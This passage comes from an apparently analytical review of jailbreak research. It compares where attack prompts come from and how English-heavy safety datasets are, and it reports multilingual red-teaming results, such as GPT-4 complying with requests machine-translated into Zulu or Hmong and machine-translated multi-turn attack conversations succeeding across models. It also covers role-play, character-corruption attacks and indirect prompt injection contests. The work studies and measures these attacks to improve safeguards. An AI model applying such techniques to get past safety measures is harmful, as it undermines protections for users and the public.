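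Scale AI published 537 of the conversations, containing 2,912 prompts. All 537 are successful jailbreaks, so the dataset is selected for success in the same way as a forum.

### A class in Rome

Student exercises are cheaper and can include failed attacks. For *Guarding the Guardrails*, a 2026 conference paper of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues had 48 master's students in Rome attack Minerva 7B, a model trained on Italian and English. Each student had a two-hour session, and the nine tasks ranged from getting the model to produce harmful information to getting it to reveal a secret word. The students worked mostly in Italian and produced 1,364 conversations, and the attack succeeded in 185 of them (13.6%).

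The researchers sorted the techniques into seven families, whose success rates ranged from 9.4% for disguised or encoded text to 17.2% for misleading the model with false or gradually escalating context. Requests with no technique succeeded 6.4% of the time. The ranking of the families is uncertain because 48 people produced all the conversations and one task had a 48% success rate. Results against a small Italian model may not apply to stronger models.

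Instructions also affect what recruited attackers find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then gave an AI attacker 45 versions of instructions originally written for people. Across 22,500 attacks, examples in the instructions were associated with higher success rates, and explicit definitions of harm with lower ones. If people respond similarly, withholding examples may have given Yu and colleagues more original prompts but a lower success rate.

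### Competitions

Public competitions attract more people than most studies can recruit, though each draws a different group. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a US government exercise that was open to any resident aged 18 or over and enrolled 457 people, as well as a challenge in Singapore on cultural bias that spanned nine countries and languages. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest with cash prizes aimed at security researchers. Gray Swan Arena, the platform behind it, has since held contests regularly, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026.

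Sign-up figures can overstate the sample size. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, report that 504 people registered for a ten-day contest but only 217 took part. About 98% of the active players completed the introductory task and 34% solved the last one. Solutions to the last task therefore come from only about a third of active players, probably the most skilled or persistent.

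Participants who stay can put in a great deal of effort. In a Gray Swan contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants had 271,588 chats with 13 models, an average of 585 chats per participant, and found 8,648 distinct successful attacks. They were hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, which is different from jailbreaking a chatbot. Prizes and scoring rules also steer participants toward attacks that earn points, which may not be the attacks a criminal would want.

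### Where the three sources agree and differ

People who write jailbreaks seem to rely heavily on pretending, whether their prompts come from forums, chat logs or recruited participants. Such prompts make up 80% of Yu and colleagues' forum collection. In Rome, the family built on impersonation and fiction appeared in 51% of conversations. Most of the seven prompts Zhao and colleagues counted in WildChat also seem, from their names, to give the model a persona. The sources agree partly because log users pasted prompts from the internet and many of Yu and colleagues' experts imitated such prompts.

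Forum users rarely posted simple excuses, but two separate groups of recruited people often used them. Disguised intent was the rarest category on the forums, while its closest equivalent in Rome was the technique that students used most often on its own, and 36 of the 48 tried it. The Rome codebook divides techniques more finely, so only the broad pattern can be compared, not the percentages.

| Source | People it represents best | What it records | Main gaps |
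|---|---|---|---|
| Forums | Enthusiasts who share prompts, and those who copy them | Reusable prompts that someone thought worth posting | Failures, private prompts, long conversations |
| Public logs | Anonymous users of free chatbots who accept publication | Whole conversations and how often prompts recur | Attempts that filters miss, reliable identities |
| Recruited participants | Students, professionals or contestants, depending on the study | Attempts under known conditions, often including failures | Attackers' own goals and choice of payload |

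The best source therefore depends on the target population. A developer worried about users who paste in a famous prompt can learn a lot from forums, and logs can show which prompts those users rely on. Recruiting newcomers and recording every attempt is a better way to estimate how easily a newcomer could break a model. None of these three sources gives a good sample of skilled criminals who keep their methods private. AI companies' own logs may contain some of these criminals' attempts, but outside researchers rarely get to see them.

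## How much safety data is not in English

Nearly half of the turns in WildChat, one of the public chat logs, are in languages other than English. The datasets researchers use to test models are much more heavily English. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, and 113 of them (78.5%) were entirely in English. Another ten were entirely in Chinese, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French had one each. The remaining 16 combined English with at least one other language. One dataset covers 106 languages, but its makers machine-translated the test cases from English. The other 143 together cover 31 languages.

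Röttger and colleagues started with 44 datasets they already knew, put the list on a website and advertised it on Twitter and Reddit, which brought in 51 more. They found the last 49 by following references from paper to paper. A Vietnamese dataset that English-speaking researchers never cite or discuss would be hard to find with these methods, so the true English share is probably somewhat lower. The review also covers datasets only up to December 17, 2024.

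The 78.5% is a share of datasets, not prompts, so the smallest dataset, with 40 prompts, counts as much as the largest, with 21.5 million. The figure also covers every kind of safety data, including 33 datasets on social bias. Only 13 datasets were built for jailbreaking, so the figure is at best a rough guide to the languages of jailbreak data.

### Counting papers

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, counted publications instead, reviewing nearly 300 from 2020 to 2024. English-only papers rose from 6 in 2020 to 118 in 2024, while papers covering other languages rose from 1 to 35, so the gap grew from 5 papers to 83. The share of papers covering other languages also rose, from one in seven to 23%, but the 2020 figure rests on too few papers to make much of that trend. About three in four papers in 2024 were English-only, close to the proportion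 among datasets.

Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never named the language they studied. Readers must infer it from the examples, as they do with the forum-sourced datasets of 2023, and can easily cite a result about English as a result about language models in general.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, August 2026) is a systematic review of research that isn't limited to English. The researchers searched three databases for work on multilingual safety and on low-resource languages, which have little text or labelled data to train on. They found about 1,500 records, or 1,300 without duplicates. They narrowed these to 242 with a keyword filter, then to 70 with a language model, and finally to 50 by reading them. The review excluded English-only papers, so it can't be used to estimate what share of the literature is English-only. It found that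 translation is still the main way of making datasets in other languages, and that African languages have fewer benchmarks than the languages of other multilingual regions.

Lemofouet and colleagues named three African benchmarks. An audit from the same month lists several more resources for Hausa and Swahili alone, including TukaBench, a jailbreak benchmark, and AfriHate, a collection of labelled tweets. The two teams defined safety data differently, and any count of such datasets depends heavily on the definition.

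### Auditing one language at a time

That audit is *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, by Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026). They argue that audits should check each language slice, the part of a multilingual dataset in one language, because a dataset can be excellent in French and poor in Hausa. They chose Hausa, Swahili and French to represent languages with little, moderate and plentiful data, though by one common measure, the share of web text, Swahili would be grouped with Hausa. They examined 21 resources, which they counted as 20 datasets because one only re-tested existing prompts. These contained 25 slices: seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French.

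For each slice they filled in a form with 31 fields. The fields cover who wrote the text, whether someone translated it and from what, who labelled it, whether a native speaker reviewed it, which harms it includes, how large it is and who may use it. They checked the answers against the paper's methods section and tables, then the dataset's web page, then the released files. Finally, they rated each slice from "none" to "severe" on six kinds of gap:

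| Kind of gap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Text that sounds locally written began as English | TukaBench's makers wrote prompts in English, translated them by machine and had native speakers correct them |
| Annotation | Nobody reports how well annotators agreed in that language | Only 6 of the 25 slices have a published figure |
| Access | The data is missing, restricted or has no license | One team advertised 17,150 labelled tweets, including Hausa, and never released them |
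| Harm coverage | Whole types of harm are absent | No Hausa slice has a label for self-harm |
| Reuse | Several datasets contain the same text | A Swahili set of 101,014 items merges three earlier collections |
| Measured quality | A study's own scores are worse for one language | Hausa policies scored below Swahili ones in a single project |

Provenance and access got steadily worse from French to Swahili to Hausa, but the other gaps followed that order less closely. Text originally written in the language covered four of six types of harm in both French and Swahili, but only two in Hausa. Swahili had the lowest reported agreement between annotators and the most recycled text. It also had originally Swahili data on misinformation, from a project on election tweets, while French had no native data on the topic. Onuoha and colleagues conclude that what gets collected depends partly on how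 much data exists and partly on what local researchers have had reason to study.

The audit has some of the weaknesses its team criticizes. One person rated each slice, and the team acknowledges that it did not measure whether a second person would have given the same ratings. The count is also inconsistent, because the team says it dropped the unreleased tweet collection but still includes it among the seven Hausa slices. Without it, there would be 19 datasets and 24 slices. Most of the material is hateful or toxic text for testing classifiers and chatbots, with only a few sets of jailbreak prompts.

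### How 14 languages become a few hundred prompts

Onuoha and colleagues illustrate a typical case with a hypothetical dataset. Its makers advertise 20,000 examples in 14 languages, but for one low-resource language it contains a few hundred machine-translated prompts that one person checked.

This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose a dataset has 20,000 examples in 14 languages. English has 12,000, ten widely used languages have 700 each, and the last three share the remaining 1,000. Hausa, one of those three, has 333, compared with about 1,430 under an even split. Nobody on the team speaks Hausa, so they machine-translate English prompts and ask a volunteer to read 20 of the translations. The volunteer finds no mistakes. A company then tests its model on the dataset and reports an evaluation "in 14 languages, including Hausa".

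The volunteer's check provides limited evidence that the translations are accurate. If 14% of them were wrong, a random sample of 20 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the check can't confidently rule out about 46 mistranslated prompts among the 333. Agreement between readers also can't be measured, because there was only one.

A real benchmark, *UbuntuGuard*, comes fairly close to this. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) used it to test safety filters in ten African languages. The final test set has 435 items in Swahili, but 98 in Igbo and 39 in Nyanja. To set their quality threshold, they had one native speaker check 20 items in each of four languages. They had no such validator for the other six, which they list as a limitation.

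### Hausa and Swahili in one pipeline

Onuoha and colleagues consider UbuntuGuard their strongest evidence because its makers processed Hausa and Swahili in the same way. To build it, Abdullahi and colleagues took some of the English questions that 155 African experts, such as health workers and lawyers, had written for an earlier project led by Google. They had GPT-5 write a policy for each question, a list of five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond. Two other models wrote dialogues that followed or broke the rules. The team then used Google Translate to translate everything into the African languages, and scored the translations with an automatic method based on a language model. After comparing these scores with the volunteers' judgments, they set the minimum score at 70.

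| Language | Country | Policy score | Dialogue score | Test items before filtering | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Kenya | 93.30 | 96.99 | 435 | 435 |
| Hausa | Nigeria | 66.37 | 93.31 | 468 | 278 |
| Yoruba | Nigeria | 54.32 | 92.37 | 317 | 144 |
| Igbo | Nigeria | 42.62 | 92.36 | 388 | 98 |
| Akan | Ghana | 94.70 | 97.92 | 313 | 313 |
| Ewe | Ghana | 95.33 | 96.93 | 345 | 345 |

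The Hausa dialogues translated well, but on average the policies fell below the project's minimum. Onuoha and colleagues infer that equal treatment led to differences in quality, and criticize the team for releasing the Hausa material anyway.

That criticism is only partly fair. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded every test item whose policy or dialogue scored below 70, which removed 41% of the Hausa items and none of the Swahili ones. The published Hausa results exclude those low-scoring translations. But the team scored only the test items to save computing costs, so the 1,656 Hausa training items may include many bad translations.

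The comparison is also less controlled than the audit suggests. The Hausa items concern Nigeria and the Swahili items Kenya, so the two sets of policies probably differed before translation. All three Nigerian languages scored below 70 on policies, while both Ghanaian languages scored above 94, even though Ewe has far fewer speakers than Hausa. The Nigerian policies may have been harder to translate, and the scoring model may score some languages inaccurately. The measured gap is real, but it's hard to say how much of it comes from Hausa itself.

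### Official tests and how their prompts were written

Governments have begun running their own multilingual tests. In the *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), official bodies from eight countries and the European Union tested two open models in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the work.

The team started with 699 English prompts. Of these, 400 came from AILuminate (a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons), 48 from a Japanese dataset and 251 from a set of attacks published by Meta. People and machines translated them into the other languages, producing over 6,000 new prompts, and native speakers checked the translations. Some languages got only part of the set.

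Translation left some odd prompts, with English names in the middle of foreign sentences and questions about Japanese media figures regardless of the prompt's language. Vij and colleagues would ideally rewrite each prompt for the local culture, but they note that the versions would then be hard to compare. If the Farsi question differs from the English one, a different answer might reflect the question instead of the language. Locally written prompts are still better for finding harms that nobody would think of in English.

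In the exercise, safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. The jailbreak result should be treated with some caution because the testers put the developer's instructions and the attack in a single message, making it less clear which instructions the model should obey. They also reported results from only one run per language, and most languages had few annotators.

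A later joint exercise tested AI agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Onuoha and colleagues report that some of its Swahili tasks were written in Kenya, but most were machine translations. They warn that readers might take the exercise as proof that Swahili safety in general has been tested, when it did not cover jailbreaking or harmful content.

Another approach is to have a language model write the prompts directly in each language. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) did this for 12 European languages in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They translated their instructions and examples from Polish, generated over 100,000 prompts per language, and kept only those that two safety classifiers both marked as unsafe. After they also filtered the answers, just over 4,000 prompts per language remained. This method avoids translating each prompt,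 but if either classifier fails to recognize a harmful request in Latvian, the request is removed from the dataset, even though a Latvian test should catch that kind of failure.

In Singapore's challenge on cultural bias, over 350 participants wrote their own attacks and drew out more than 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) However, the challenge provides little evidence about jailbreaks.

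Most multilingual safety benchmarks still include only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The Frontier Model Forum lists AILuminate as covering English, French and Chinese, with Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese planned. The Forum also points out that if a model saw the English version of an old benchmark in training, it may already have learned the answers to a translated version.

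### What the counts can show

These counts are good evidence that researchers know little about model safety in many languages. If no dataset contains a Hausa prompt about self-harm, those datasets can't support a claim that a model handles such prompts well. Funders can also use the counts to see where new data would help most. But the counts cannot show that models are less safe in Hausa, because a model may apply what it learned in English to other languages. In one experiment by Krasnodębska and colleagues, a small model given refusal training only in English did about as well across 12 languages as one trained in all of them, though a larger model did worse.

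Onuoha and colleagues see a link between missing data and unsafe behavior, though they call it a correspondence and not proof of a cause. AI companies have mostly blocked attacks that translate a single harmful message into an African language, and data for testing single messages is fairly common. Attacks spread over a whole conversation still work, and the audit found almost no Hausa or Swahili data for testing those.

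They write that conversational attacks succeed about as often in English, the language with the most safety data, as in Hausa, so a shortage of Hausa data is unlikely to be the main reason these attacks work in Hausa. Models may be bad at resisting long conversations in any language.

### What an English-only study may claim

An English-only study can prove that an attack exists, estimate how often it works with English prompts like those tested, and compare two models on those prompts, but its conclusions should specify the language. JailbreakBench, a well-known set of jailbreak tests, is in English (Abdullahi and colleagues list it as covering a single language), and so are HarmBench's requests. Neither benchmark's name includes the language, so anyone quoting a score from them should add "in English".

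Claims about all users need more. Suppose English makes up a share w of the attempts and the attack success rate (ASR) in English is a. With no data on the other languages, their ASR could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate satisfies

$$wa \le a_{\text{all}} \le wa + (1-w)$$

If 53% of attempts are in English, the same share as turns in WildChat, and the English ASR is 10%, the overall ASR could be between 5.3% and 52.3%. If 90% of attempts are in English, the range narrows to between 9% and 19%, so an English-only test may be adequate for estimating the average on a service where few users write in other languages.

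## Experiments that put the same requests in several languages

Researchers measure how the attack success rate (ASR) differs between languages by sending a model the same requests in several languages and comparing the answers. The first such experiments seemed to show that models were simply less safe in languages with little training data. Later experiments are harder to interpret, because changing the language also changes how well the model understands the request and how reliably anyone can score the answer.

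### Translation as an attack in 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, machine-translated AdvBench's 520 harmful requests into 12 languages. They sent these to GPT-4 without any jailbreak prompt, translated the answers back into English and labelled them by hand. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the requests in English, compared with 79% for a group of four low-resource languages.

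The 79% counts a request as a success if it worked in any of the four. The rates for single languages were lower:

| Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

Yong and colleagues compared the 79% success rate, which applies to an attacker who can try all four languages, with the rate for the most upvoted jailbreak prompt on the website Jailbreak Chat. That prompt succeeded on 55.8% of the requests in one try, and Zulu alone did about as well. If successes in the four languages had been independent, the combined rate would have been 84%. The actual rate was close to that, so a request that failed in one language often worked in another.

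The "unclear" column counts responses in which GPT-4 produced nonsense, translated the request instead of answering it, or misread a word. GPT-4 gave fewer harmful answers in Hmong than in Zulu, but only because more of its Hmong responses were unclear. It hardly ever refused a request in Hmong, and 86% of its clear responses in that language were harmful, compared with 76% in Zulu.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers do the translating. Their dataset, MultiJail, contains 315 English requests and translations into nine languages. They sent the requests to two models, with these results:

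| | English | High-resource languages | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

The trend is the same as in the other study, but the rates are much lower, partly because the two teams chose different low-resource languages. Both teams tested Bengali on the same version of GPT-4 and got almost the same result, 12.7% for Deng and colleagues and 13.3% for Yong and colleagues.

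Deng and colleagues repeated the test with the top-voted prompt from Jailbreak Chat added to every request. They left the prompt in English and translated only the request. ChatGPT's rate was 72.1% for English requests and averaged 80.9% for the other nine languages. GPT-4's rates were 28.3% and 40.7%. The rates no longer rose steadily from high-resource to low-resource languages, perhaps because the jailbreak prompt mattered more than the language of the request. An English forum prompt can therefore be useful in a multilingual test, though one prompt is weak evidence for a general rule.

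### Single messages and long conversations

Translation alone has since become a much weaker attack. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. When sent single messages from MultiJail, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with rates of 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. The differences between languages were not statistically significant.

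Marx and Dunaiski contrast this with a rate of 83% for Swahili in 2023, and Onuoha and colleagues repeat the comparison in their audit. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the 83% must come from the 2023 test with the jailbreak prompt attached, which Marx and Dunaiski did not repeat. With translation alone, ChatGPT's 2023 rates for Swahili, Bengali and a third low-resource language averaged 14.9%, so they add up to about 44.8%. Bengali accounts for 28.3 points of that, which leaves at most 16.5% for Swahili. Marx and Dunaiski also used only 47 requests, so one more harmful answer would raise a rate by about two points.

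Conversations were far more effective. Marx and Dunaiski took 55 of the successful conversations that Scale AI's professional testers had recorded in English, translated the attackers' messages by machine, and sent them to each model in order. The share of conversations that produced harmful answers ranged widely between models:

| Language | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% | 83.6% |
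| Afrikaans | 60.0% | 78.2% |
| Swahili | 41.8% | 70.9% |
| Xhosa | 21.8% | 58.2% |
| Zulu | 21.8% | 58.2% |

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiple turns, because only the conversations were selected for having already worked on some model. A fair comparison would use the same requests in both forms. The results do show that published English conversations can be reused in other languages, even when translated by machine.

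Conversations in Xhosa and Zulu also produced more irrelevant and garbled responses, and Marx and Dunaiski attribute the lower success rates in these languages to poor translation rather than better safeguards. To test this, they asked native speakers to correct the opening message and carry on the conversation themselves. The success rate rose by 12.3 points in Xhosa and 12.7 in Zulu, but it also rose by 15.3 points in English, where there was nothing to translate. The speakers adapted to each answer, which the automated version could not do, and that alone could account for the gains in Xhosa and Zulu. In Swahili, where only one speaker took part, the rate rose by one point.

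Bad translation probably spoiled some of the attacks, as the garbled responses suggest. But the languages with the worst translations also had the least text on the web, so the models may have struggled with them even if the translations had been good. Skill also mattered, as the success rates of the three Zulu speakers ranged from 29% to 79%.

### A third outcome: deflection

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports unclear responses as a main result. It classifies every response as a refusal, a jailbreak or a deflection, in which the model neither refuses nor complies. For example, a model deflects if someone asks in Yoruba for the forbidden lemon cake recipe and it replies with a paragraph about lemon trees.

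Their benchmark covers Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Xhosa and Yoruba, and has three sets of harmful requests:

| Set | Requests | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|---|
| Translated | 100 | Requests from the English benchmark JailbreakBench, with their Western details kept |
| Adapted | 100 | The same requests, rewritten in English with African names, places and institutions, then translated |
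| Locally authored | 343 | New requests written in English by people in Nigeria, then translated and adjusted for each language's region |

Native speakers corrected the initial machine translations. The benchmark also includes harmless requests and versions of the authored requests that mix English with the African language. When Onuoha and colleagues checked the public release, it contained 300 of the 986 prompts described for Hausa.

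The table shows the average for 16 models and four of the individual results, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The figures for African languages are averages over six languages, excluding Xhosa.

| Model | ASR, English | ASR, African | Refusal, English | Refusal, African | Deflection, English | Deflection, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% | 38.1% | 56.3% | 17.8% | 3.8% | 44.1% |
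| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 81.0% | 43.4% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| Grok-4 | 23.1% | 9.0% | 72.1% | 78.7% | 4.8% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 76.0% | 53.6% | 21.9% | 44.0% |
| Average of 16 | 15.8% | 17.2% | 78.1% | 62.7% | 6.1% | 20.1% |

Language affected the models' responses even though the average ASR hardly changed. Refusals fell by 15 points, and deflections rose by nearly as much. The ASR also moved in opposite directions for different models, rising by 18.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and falling by 14.1 for Grok-4.

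GPT-3.5 shows most clearly that a stable ASR doesn't mean equal safety. It complied about as often in African languages as in English, but refused less than a third as often. Excluding deflections, it complied with 41% of requests in English and 68% in the African languages. For all 16 models, the corresponding rates are 17% and 22%.

That calculation assumes the model would have treated the deflected requests like the others if it had understood them. The mixed-language prompts partly test this assumption, because the English words should help the model understand. For GPT-4o, mixing in English cut deflection from 21.6% to 13.0%, but the ASR also fell slightly, from 25.9% to 24.2%. The model mostly refused the additional requests it now understood. In 11 of the 12 models tested this way, the average ASR changed by less than four points.

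Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception. Its deflection rate fell from about 60% to 9%, and its ASR rose from under 3% to 26.8%. Its low ASR in African languages was therefore poor evidence that its safeguards would hold up against this simple variation. The jump is so much larger than for any other model that a technical cause is worth checking for, such as answers that were cut off in one of the tests.

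Models sometimes deflect requests they understand. The judge's instructions also counted evasive and incomplete answers as deflections, and Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the English requests, which it presumably understood. Deflections of harmless requests are better evidence of a failure to understand, since a model has less reason to dodge such requests. GPT-4o deflected 13% of the harmless requests in English, 39% in Amharic and 40% in Yoruba.

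Akinode and colleagues also add the ASR and the deflection rate to get a combined failure rate. This makes sense as a measure of how well a product serves Yoruba speakers, but it is misleading as a measure of danger because a garbled answer doesn't help an attacker. Publishing all three rates is more informative.

### Separating the request from the language

People who write requests for an African setting may change what is being asked as well as the language. Akinode and colleagues also ran the English versions of all three sets, which makes it possible to look at the two changes separately. This table gives the ASR in English and the mean over the seven African languages:

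| Model | Original, English | Original, African | Adapted, English | Adapted, African | Authored, English | Authored, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.0% | 11.4% | 9.3% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | 3.0% | 15.0% | 23.0% | 28.1% | 23.6% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0% | 4.4% | 11.0% | 7.9% | 19.8% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0.0% | 19.3% | 12.0% | 20.3% | 22.2% | 19.8% |

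For GPT-5.2, the content of the request mattered more than its language. Its attack success rate in English rose from 1.0% on the original requests to 7.0% on the adapted ones and 9.3% on the authored ones. Translating the authored requests added 3.4 points. Claude Opus 4.8 was less likely to comply with the adapted and authored requests in African languages than in English.

The ASR on the authored set is probably inflated, most of all for GPT-5.2, because the researchers filtered out requests that GPT-5.2 trivially refused. The authored set also has a different mix of topics, with 59% of its requests about physical harm or fraud.

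The adapted set is better evidence because it covers the same 100 requests as the original, and Akinode and colleagues describe no such filter for it. The rise from 1.0% to 7.0% is only six more requests, but all nine models in the detailed results had a higher ASR on the adapted English requests than on the originals. GPT-4o's rose by 20 points.

It is less clear that African culture is the reason, because adapting a request also made it longer and more specific. In the cake example, "give me a lemon cake recipe" might become a question about the mandazi sold at a certain market in Mombasa. Models may be worse at recognizing any forbidden request that contains local detail. Researchers could test this by adding a similar amount of detail about, say, Canadian towns.

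For DeepSeek-3.2, the apparent effect of language depended on the choice of requests. Moving from English to African languages raised its ASR from zero to 19.3% on the original set but lowered it slightly on the authored set. JailbreakBench has been public since 2024, so DeepSeek may have learned to refuse its English requests. If so, the original set compares familiar English text with unfamiliar translations and exaggerates how much weaker the model's refusals are in other languages.

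### How well the judge reads each language

All these rates depend on labels from GPT-4.1, which processed the requests and responses in their original languages. To check those labels, Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers per language label the responses of five models to the same 50 requests. The first three columns of figures show the native speakers' majority labels, and the last shows how often GPT-4.1's labels matched them.

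| Language | Refusal | Harmful answer | Deflection | Agreement with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% | 79.8% |
| Hausa | 42.8% | 47.6% | 9.6% | 69.5% |
| Chichewa | 36.4% | 41.6% | 22.0% | 66.1% |
| Yoruba | 26.8% | 34.4% | 38.8% | 60.6% |
| Igbo | 26.8% | 22.0% | 51.2% | 57.8% |
| Amharic | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% | 57.0% |

The models refused only 15.2% of the requests in Amharic, compared with 61.6% in Swahili, even though Amharic ranks as the safest language by ASR and Swahili ranks third. Amharic has its own script, which many models break into an inefficiently large number of pieces. Akinode and colleagues suspect that this makes Amharic harder for the models to understand.

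GPT-4.1 agreed with the native speakers on 57.0% of the Amharic responses, but a judge that labeled every response a deflection would have done about as well, because the speakers gave most of them that label. In Swahili, GPT-4.1 did far better than a judge that always answered "refusal". The agreement figures exclude responses that the three speakers each labeled differently, including 36 of the 250 in Amharic. Two newer judges, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5, agreed with the Amharic speakers 62.6% and 60.1% of the time.

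Native speakers put GPT-5.2's ASR at 25.7% on the 50 requests, while GPT-4.1 had put it at 9.3% on the full set in the same languages. The native speakers' figures were also higher for the other four models. The 50 requests may have been harder than the rest, or GPT-4.1 may miss many harmful answers in African languages. The agreement figures alone aren't enough to correct for such misses, because the direction of the errors also matters.

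Akinode and colleagues also ran an automated attack that corrupts some of the characters in a request. It tries up to seven levels of corruption, stopping when the judge labels a response a success. On the authored requests, GPT-5.2's ASR rose from 9.3% to 19.8% in English and from 12.7% to 31.4% in the African languages, so the gap grew from about 3 points to nearly 12. Some of that growth may be real, but false positives could also have added to it, because each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake and it is probably least reliable in the African languages.

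### English and Mexican Spanish

Spanish has plenty of training data, so models should have less trouble understanding it. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) compared US English with Mexican Spanish using only human judges. Experienced testers wrote 363 attacks in English, each in a text-only version and a version with an image. Two native speakers translated them and a third checked the result. The researchers sent every version to four models, and nine native speakers rated each response for harm from 1 to 5.

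Any rating above 1 counted as a success, so a rating of mildly harmful counted as much as one of extremely harmful. The ASR here is the share of ratings above 1, not the share of responses that a majority of annotators considered harmful.

| Model | English ASR | Spanish ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |
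| All four | 27.8% | 22.6% |

Overall, the attacks worked less well in Spanish than in English, whereas the 2023 studies found that translation made attacks work better. The most vulnerable model was Pixtral Large in English but Qwen Omni in Spanish, mainly because Pixtral's rate dropped so far. On the full harm scale, Qwen's estimated increase from English to Spanish was small enough to be due to chance.

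Ford and colleagues attribute the results to how developers train models. They argue that human feedback in English makes models sensitive to the rhetoric of English attacks, such as role-play. On this account, the same rhetoric is less effective in Spanish, while harmful images work as well or better because they depend less on language. But a model trained to recognize attacks in English could just as easily be worse at recognizing them in Spanish, which would make Spanish attacks more successful. Since the explanation fits either result, the one that occurred gives it little support.

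The evidence for a split between words and images is also weaker than it first appears. It rests on odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Ford and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.45 for role-play in Spanish compared with English, but their appendix shows that this figure measures how much role-play's lead over another technique, adding distracting noise, shrank in Spanish. The odds of success were 3.2 times as high for role-play as for noise in English but only 1.5 times as high in Spanish, and 1.5 divided by 3.2 is roughly 0.45.

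The odds ratio of 1.58 for harmful images also seems to be relative, with text placed inside an image as the comparison. It could mean that harmful images became more effective in Spanish, or that their effectiveness fell less than that of text inside an image. Across all attacks that included an image, the ASR fell from 26.7% to 22.6%.

### Could the annotators explain the difference?

One group of nine people rated all the English responses and a different group of nine rated all the Spanish ones, so the effect of language can't be separated from the effect of who did the rating. If the Mexican annotators had a higher threshold for calling a response harmful, the ASR in Spanish would be lower even if the models behaved identically in both languages.

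Ford and colleagues reply that more lenient annotators would lower every model's score, whereas here two models swapped ranks. This rules out a uniformly more lenient panel as the explanation, but the panels may still have disagreed about particular kinds of response.

Suppose two models each give 100 responses to attacks about lemon cake. Model P hides the recipe in a story 40 times and states it bluntly 10 times. Model Q hides it 5 times and states it bluntly 30 times. Both models do exactly the same in Spanish. The American annotators count both kinds of response as harmful, while the Mexican annotators count only the blunt ones:

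| | American panel | Mexican panel |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 50% | 10% |
| Model Q | 35% | 30% |

The ranking reverses although neither model changed. The same disagreement would make role-play look less effective in Spanish, since role-play tends to produce stories. There is no direct evidence that the two panels differed in this way, but the design can't rule it out.

The researchers chose the nine Americans from a pool of 12 so that the panels had similar ages and genders. They also point out that agreement was about equally high within each panel, at 0.908 in English and 0.916 in Spanish on AC2, which corrects for chance and is more reliable than kappa when some labels are very common. But each panel could be consistent and still apply different standards from the other.

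For all 18 annotators together, Ford and colleagues report an AC2 of 0.974 in the text and 0.874 in the appendix. The lower figure is probably right, since the appendix also gives 0.974 as the result for Claude's English responses. An AC2 of 0.874 is below the figures for both panels, which means there was more disagreement between the panels than within them. We would expect this if the models behaved differently in Spanish, but also if the panels had different standards.

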